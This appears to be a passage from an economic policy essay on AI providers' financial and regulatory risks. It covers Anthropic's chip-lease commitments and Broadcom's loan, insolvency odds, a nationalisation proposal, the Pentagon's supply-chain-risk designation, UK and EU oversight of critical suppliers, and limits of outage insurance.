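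Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, compares that with the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease of computing capacity. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom may have conflicts of interest because it is both a supplier and a financier.

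A guarantee from a supplier such as Broadcom causes less moral hazard than one from taxpayers, because the supplier would lose its own money and so has a reason to check whether Anthropic can pay. But the supplier also profits from each chip it sells, so it may guarantee more than an independent lender would.

A lower interest rate makes a company safer if it borrows the same amount. Interest on $100 billion is $8.5 billion a year at 8.5% and $5.75 billion at 5.75%. At the lower rate, the company would have to borrow about $148 billion before its annual interest reached $8.5 billion. The guarantee therefore raises the risk of insolvency only if it leads the company to borrow roughly 50% more, or if the extra projects earn less than the old ones.

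AI companies seem to be committing very large sums. Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure through 2045, of which $70.7 billion is due within 12 months, according to International Business Times. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 许 reports, so its commitments are about 13 times its annualized revenue of about $67 billion.

In November 2025, OpenAI, the more dominant company, had commitments of about 70 times its annual revenue. This fits the argument, but the comparison is weak because the two figures are a year apart, the commitments run for different periods, and OpenAI expected its revenue to grow very fast.

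A provider can become insolvent if its revenue is too low to cover its commitments. Suppose its revenue next year is equally likely to be anything from $50 billion to $150 billion. If it has to pay out $60 billion, it has a 10% chance of falling short. If it has to pay out $90 billion, the chance is 40%, but having $30 billion in the bank would bring it back down to 10%.

Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to EconoTimes (2026). That is more than it has to pay in the next year. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares, money it never has to repay. A leading company can raise money this way much more easily than a small one, so in this respect dominance makes insolvency less likely.

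The cushion may matter less if trouble comes suddenly. Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, according to 许, but a lease can be as binding as a loan. Its prospectus warns that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its use of Broadcom's $42 billion to pay them. One missed payment could turn a shortage of cash into insolvency. A small provider can sign the same kind of contract, but few lenders would let it commit as much.

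### Nationalisation as a kind of rescue

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities if the money runs out. They think the companies' products are useful to the public even if the products never make enough profit for shareholders.

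Their plan would protect customers without protecting investors. It would give no golden parachute to executives or investors, and would bring staff pay into line with the civil service. If lenders expected to lose their money when a failing company went into public ownership, they would have no reason to lend at lower rates. The plan would make an insolvency less severe, because the service would continue, without making one more likely.

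Those terms would be hard to keep. A government that took over OpenAI would need Oracle's data centres immediately, so it might pay Oracle in full to keep them running, which would rescue Oracle's lenders despite the terms.

Schneier and Sanders also weaken their case by describing the best models as basically commodities, with free competitors only a few months behind. If so, most customers could switch models, and the public would lose less than Schneier and Sanders suggest. They wrote in August 2026, before Anthropic's record share sale, so the market has not yet rejected the company.

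### When a government cuts off access

A government that depends on an AI company may also want control over it. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of Claude. Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its contracts, so some customers can lose access to a model that still works.

A federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Anthropic has asked the full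 court to rehear the case.

Claude's importance probably contributed to the dispute. If Claude had been an obscure product, the Pentagon could have bought another model and ignored Anthropic's conditions, but officials wanted Claude and wanted to use it without restrictions.

Market share explains much less. ChatGPT had by far the larger audience, but OpenAI avoided a designation by reaching an agreement with the Pentagon. The appeals court's reasoning would apply to a provider of any size, because any company that updates its own model can influence that model. The immediate cause was a disagreement over terms, and a small company that refused the same request might have lost its contract just as quickly.

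Dominance can also protect a provider from this kind of action, because a government that barred a model most of its contractors use would disrupt its own work. The designation did not stop ordinary customers from using Claude, and its consumer audience grew rapidly during the dispute. One case isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger, but it shows that outages aren't the only reason to have a second provider.

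### Suppliers under financial oversight

Banks can't easily inspect a large supplier, so British and European regulators have begun to do it for them. In Britain, a critical third party is a supplier that so many financial firms depend on that problems at the supplier could disrupt them all at once. The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on those four for their infrastructure.

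Five more suppliers followed in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) describes the joint oversight by the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Form3, a payment processor, is tiny compared with Microsoft. Its place on the list shows that a supplier can be critical because of what it does, without a large share of a big market.

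The EU's equivalent comes from its Digital Operational Resilience Act. In November 2025, the three European authorities that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets published their first list of critical technology suppliers. The 19 suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM and SAP.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine British designations, and neither was on that first European list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, are on the lists as cloud suppliers. British oversight covers only the services that the financial system relies on, so designating Google's cloud business does not by itself bring Gemini under inspection. When a bank rents Claude through Amazon, regulators oversee the supplier of the computers but may not oversee the supplier of the model.

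The Bank of England's survey found that banks are using AI they buy for more of their important work, which makes this gap matter more. The Treasury says it may add suppliers but expects the total to stay small.

British regulators can demand information from a critical supplier, commission an independent review, give it directions and publicly censure it. As a last resort, they can restrict its sales to financial firms. The supplier must test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and plan for how customers would manage if a service ended.

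European overseers can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier may decline a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can then make banks suspend or stop using the service.

These powers should make outages somewhat rarer at the suppliers they cover, because testing and incident reports expose weaknesses that customers can't see. Planning for the end of a service should reduce the harm if it ends. The powers do less to prevent insolvency, because neither regime requires a supplier to hold more capital. Oracle can therefore be critical to British finance with a credit rating one notch above junk. Inspections of resilience also might not catch a model's wrong answers.

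Official designation might also strengthen the belief in a rescue, since lenders can infer from it that the authorities fear the supplier's failure. Regulators of the largest banks faced the same problem, but they combined designation with higher capital requirements. To limit the effect, the British rules forbid suppliers to present designation as an endorsement. Designation doesn't give a supplier emergency loans from the central bank or any other promise of money.

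Researchers could test this by comparing the borrowing costs of newly designated suppliers with those of similar companies before and after the announcement. Oracle would be a difficult case to use because S&P cut its rating a day before the British announcement, and the designated company is a British subsidiary. A designation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be a much better test.

### What insurers cover

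A business can insure against an outage at its supplier, usually through a cyber policy, but the cover often begins only after a waiting period of several hours. With an eight-hour wait, a customer would have received nothing for Claude's three-hour outage on 3 September 2026. Many policies also exclude a supplier's insolvency, which is the failure a rescue is supposed to prevent.

Insurers limit this cover because one event can produce thousands of claims. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million if the customer's provider fails, and every provider has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The insurer pays an average of $10 million a year whichever providers the customers choose. If the customers are spread evenly across ten providers that fail independently, the insurer will almost never pay more than $300 million in a year. If they all use one provider, the insurer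 has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in a year.

The insurer needs far more capital in the second case, so it raises prices, lowers the limit on each policy or refuses some customers. After the CrowdStrike update, the insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of those losses.

Insurance could lower the failure rate if insurers charged less safe providers higher premiums. But customers usually buy the outage policies, so a provider that frequently fails doesn't pay a higher premium. Insurers can reward customers for keeping a tested backup, which reduces the damage from an outage.

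Liability insurance would give a provider a more direct reason to prevent faults, but insurers have become wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims from generative AI. A provider without cover has to pay for the harm itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful as long as it has the money.
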